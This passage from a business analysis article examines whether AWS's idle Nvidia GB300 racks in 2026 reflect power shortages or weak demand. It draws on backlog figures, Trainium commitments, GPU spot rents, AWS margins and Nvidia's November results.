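Trainium is easily large enough to make up the difference. By the first quarter of 2026, customers had committed to spend more than $225 billion on it, and its third generation was nearly fully subscribed, according to MarketBeat's *Amazon.com Q1 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026).

Amazon has not published how the chips AWS installs are split between Nvidia and Trainium, so it is unclear whether its stock of uninstalled Nvidia racks is growing. To match the forecast deliveries, GB300 GPUs would have to make up 29% of those chips if a rack costs $4 million, or 39% if it costs $3 million. If their actual share is lower, the stock is growing. These thresholds are approximate because the August forecast covered only US facilities, while Jassy appeared to be speaking about AWS as a whole.

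The installation rate also allows a rough check of whether AWS has enough power. If AWS installs 54,000 GB300 GPUs a month, they need about 121 MW with cooling. If the other 131,000 accelerators need 1 kW each, including their share of servers and cooling, they need another 131 MW. The total of about 252 MW would leave 73 MW for ordinary servers out of the 325 MW that AWS added in an average month of 2025. AWS has probably added power faster in 2026, so it may have enough in total. But the margin is thin, and spare power in one state can't supply a data center in another, so some sites could easily run short even if the company as a whole did not.

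Jassy added that customers were "gobbling it up" almost as fast as AWS installed capacity, but that leaves out any racks still in warehouses.

### Could weak demand explain the idle racks?

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI industry's claims, read the October report as a reason to question demand. His suspicion is reasonable, because a company with too few customers would also have racks in warehouses and would rather tell investors that it was waiting for electricity.

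A power shortage and a shortage of customers should have different effects elsewhere, however.

| | If sites lack power | If customers are lacking | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rent for running GPUs | High | Falling | One index rose 40% between January and October |
| New racks | Amazon still wants them | Amazon defers or cancels them | Amazon takes them earlier and plans to add 2 million GPUs |
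| Installed servers | Nearly full | Partly empty, with lower profit margins | AWS's margin rose from about 35% to 39% in a year |
| Spending to get power sooner | Worth paying extra | Hard to justify | Gas turbines, fuel cells and housing for electricians |

Weak demand is a particularly poor explanation for the early deliveries. If AWS lacked customers, it could have left the racks with its suppliers, who were already bearing the cost, but it changed its process to own them sooner. That is an expensive thing to do for appearances, so it indicates that Amazon's managers expect demand for the racks, though they could be wrong.

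AWS's profit margin helps show whether weak demand is the cause, because servers running without customers still depreciate, while racks in storage generally do not. If AWS had installed many servers that nobody rented, its costs would have risen without matching sales. The comparison makes 2026 look somewhat better than it should, since Amazon recorded $1.8 billion of severance costs in the third quarter of 2025 and some of that fell on AWS. Even so, AWS would not have a margin near 39% after a year of very rapid construction if large numbers of its running servers had no customers.

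All of this suggests that racks were waiting in 2026 because of power or some other delay at the site, such as cooling or a shortage of electricians. Amazon's evidence that customers will still want the hardware in 2029 is weaker.

### What "sold out" means

Jassy said in October that AWS had sold its large blocks of capacity for 2026, most of those for 2027 and some of those for 2028. StatementDog's *亞馬遜 (AMZN) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026) summarizes his similar remarks on the July earnings call as saying that capacity for both 2027 and 2028 was mostly reserved. The October statement is the better source because it is a direct quotation and is more cautious about 2028.

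Many articles repeat the statement, but nearly all of them trace it to Jassy. *Amazon earnings preview* (Bishop, 2026), for example, describes AWS as booked for this year and most of next, based on his remarks. Jassy knows the contracts in detail, but he also has to defend $220 billion of spending.

Selling out also depends on supply. If AWS can deliver 5 GW in a year, it sells out whether customers ask for 5.1 GW or 10 GW. Amazon has not published the size of the requests it turned down. *Amazon delivers disappointing 3Q results and offers cautious outlook for holiday period* (D'Innocenzio, 2026) reports that Jassy told investors in the summer that even $220 billion would not buy enough capacity for all of 2026's demand. He did not say how large the shortfall would be.

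A small number of buyers take the large blocks of capacity. Millward reports that Amazon can see deals of hundreds of megawatts, and some of a gigawatt, stretching into 2029. Few companies can sign a contract for a gigawatt, so a handful of AI developers and large technology companies could take most of the capacity for 2027. AWS holds back some capacity for EC2 and for Bedrock, its service for running AI models, but Jassy said that it could not meet all requests there either. That shortfall is better evidence of broad demand, because many thousands of customers use those services.

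### The $578 billion backlog

Backlog is the value of contracts that customers have signed for services AWS has not yet delivered. It has nearly tripled in a year.

| Date | Backlog | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | $200 billion | MarketBeat |
| March 2026 | $364 billion | Belcourt |
| June 2026 | $496 billion | EconoTimes |
| September 2026 | $578 billion | 鲍 |

The first figure comes from MarketBeat's *Amazon.com Q3 2025 Earnings Call Transcript* (2025) and the second from an automated company review by Belcourt. The June figure covers all of Amazon's contracts longer than a year, most of which belong to AWS. The latest total comes from *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会* (鲍, 2026), an account of the October call.

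Two customers account for much of the increase. OpenAI signed a $38 billion contract in November 2025 and expanded it by $100 billion in February 2026. Anthropic has since committed to at least $110 billion, and Belcourt notes that the March figure excluded Anthropic's contract. These commitments total $248 billion. If Amazon counted them in full, they would make up 84% of the growth in backlog between September 2025 and June 2026 and 43% of the latest total. The true share is somewhat lower because both companies have already used part of what they bought. Amazon's filing gives no breakdown by customer, as EconoTimes points out.

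This concentration matters because both companies depend partly on investors to pay for computing. Amazon owns a stake in Anthropic and agreed in February to invest in OpenAI, so some of the money AWS receives from them may have come from Amazon.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's sales make their commitments more believable. Each company had annualized revenue reportedly approaching $30 billion in early 2026, according to the Jassy letter published by Amazon (2026). Anthropic's minimum commitment averages $11 billion a year over ten years, which it can plausibly pay if its revenue holds up, although it also buys computing from other suppliers.

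The $578 billion backlog comes to about $90 billion a year when spread over 6.4 years, the average time left on Amazon's long-term contracts in June. That is roughly half of AWS's current annualized sales of $184 billion. Jassy projects growth above 40% in both 2027 and 2028, which would take annual sales well above $300 billion. Most of those sales would have to come from contracts AWS has not yet signed and from customers who pay as they go.

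Late data centers also make the backlog larger, because AWS removes a contract's value only as it delivers the service. If a site has no power, the value of the service it was meant to provide stays in the backlog. The backlog shows that customers have promised to pay, but it can also rise because AWS is delivering late.

The backlog is even weaker evidence about Nvidia racks. Trainium commitments of more than $225 billion equaled nearly half of the March backlog and Anthropic's contract combined. A customer that has reserved Trainium capacity has no direct use for a GB300 rack, though the Trainium chips may compete with Nvidia racks for power.

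### Sales growth and rents

Sales are better evidence of demand than contracts, because AWS can record a sale only once it has delivered the service. AWS's sales grew 39.3% in the third quarter of 2026, compared with 20.2% a year earlier. This growth shows that customers were paying for capacity almost as soon as AWS could provide it.

Much of that growth did not come directly from AI. AWS sold $42.2 billion of services in the second quarter, about $11.3 billion more than a year before. Its AI business had annualized revenue of more than $25 billion, or a little over $6 billion a quarter. Even if AWS had earned nothing from AI in mid-2025, AI would explain only about 55% of the increase. The rest came from ordinary computing, storage and databases. Some of that spending is a side effect of AI, since companies that run models on AWS also store their data there, but 39% growth in revenue does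 not mean that demand for GPUs grew 39%.

Customers may also pay for capacity they leave idle, if their contracts set a minimum. Data on actual use is scarce. The number of tokens, or fragments of words, that Bedrock processes grew nearly 17-fold in a year, and Fortune 500 companies spent nearly seven times as much on the service (Millward). Running finished models for users, rather than training new ones, brings in well over half of AWS's AI revenue. These figures reflect real use by many companies, but Trainium was already processing most Bedrock tokens in October 2025, according to The Stack's *Matt Garman*, so this growth is also weak evidence of a need for Nvidia racks.

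Spot rents are the best available evidence of demand for Nvidia hardware. In October, rents were strong for the B200 and for much older chips, including the A100, which Nvidia introduced in 2020, according to a note by Rich Privorotsky of Goldman Sachs that 龙 quotes. Customers with a choice would give up the oldest and slowest chips first, so high rents for the A100 are hard to explain without a shortage of running GPUs.

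Privorotsky's note is partly optimistic, but he also thought that too much capital was chasing too little powered capacity, and that the resulting change in prices could become violent. High rents today attract construction that may lower them later. The B200 index was 29% below its October level as recently as January, so these prices can move a long way within months.

龙 argues that chips stuck in warehouses are keeping rents high because they supply no computing. AWS probably has too few racks in warehouses to raise rents much. Releasing all 252,000 GPUs in the $14 billion maximum at once would help customers, but AWS installs that many accelerators about every six weeks.

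### The shortage that was supposed to end by 2027

Kalyanaraman's 2023 promise that AWS's capacity shortage would end by 2027 now looks wrong, either because AWS built less than it planned or because customers wanted more capacity than it expected.

The second explanation fits better, although Amazon's 2023 construction plan is not public. AWS sales grew only 13% in 2023, to about $91 billion. At that pace, they would have reached about $131 billion in 2026, but AWS took in $126 billion in the first nine months of 2026 alone. AWS also built enough to have twice as much power by October 2025 as in 2022.

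The missed promise is therefore mild evidence against weak demand, but it is also a reason to doubt the current forecasts. AWS's planners made their 2023 estimate when growth was near its lowest, and it was too low. They are now ordering GPUs for 2028 while growth is at its highest in nearly five years, and the same habit of extending recent trends could make their new estimate too high.

In October 2025, Jassy told analysts that for the industry "maybe the bottleneck is power", and that it might move to chips at some point (The Stack). He described capacity as a combination of power, data centers and chips, mainly Trainium and Nvidia's, according to CRN's *Amazon Q3 Results*. AWS can sell only as much capacity as the scarcest of the three allows.

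A year later, Amazon seems to face more than one shortage. It takes racks early because it fears losing them, stores some because their sites lack power, and has to divide scarce memory between AI accelerators and ordinary servers. These shortages can coexist because they affect different places and dates. For example, a company may have more racks than it can use in Oregon in September but not enough for Ohio in March.

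Amazon also plans to offer Trainium outside AWS by the end of 2027, which Jassy attributed to strong customer demand (鲍). If buyers install the chips in their own buildings, Amazon could earn money from them without finding the electricity to run them.

### Microsoft's admission and Nvidia's November results

Speaking about Microsoft's unplugged chips in November 2025, Satya Nadella said he lacked "warm shells", meaning finished buildings with power and cooling.

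Nadella's statement is stronger than anything Amazon has said publicly, because a chief executive volunteered it. But it is vaguer than the Amazon emails, since he did not say how many chips Microsoft had in inventory. Together, the two cases make it more likely that power delays affect the largest cloud companies generally, and less likely that AWS simply planned badly. They are weaker evidence in the dispute about demand, because both companies have the same reason to blame electricity. The B200 index reached its low two months after Nadella spoke, so a shortage of powered buildings did not guarantee high chip rents.

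Nvidia's results are the most important new evidence since the October reports. On 17 November, Nvidia reported data center revenue of $107.6 billion for the three months to 25 October, 110% more than a year earlier. According to Kerravala, it also raised its growth forecast for the fiscal year ending in January 2028 from about 70% to about 75%.

These figures show that the companies building data centers still want chips. If power delays or a lack of customers had led many of them to postpone deliveries, Nvidia would have had little reason to raise its forecast. But Nvidia records a sale when it delivers the hardware, so its revenue doesn't show whether a rack is serving customers or sitting in an Amazon warehouse without power.

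The speed of the Vera Rubin launch is more relevant to power, because a rack needs power to enter production. If the largest cloud companies got the new racks running in about a month, they had at least some halls ready. But they would naturally have sent the first racks to their best-prepared sites, and Kerravala does not say how AWS compared with the others.

龙 extends Amazon's situation to every company competing for Nvidia's chips and suggests that tens of billions of dollars' worth of hardware may be idle across the industry. Nvidia's data center sales average about $36 billion a month. If its customers took an average of one month to store, install and test what they bought, about that much hardware would not yet be running, even if every site had power and every rack had a customer.
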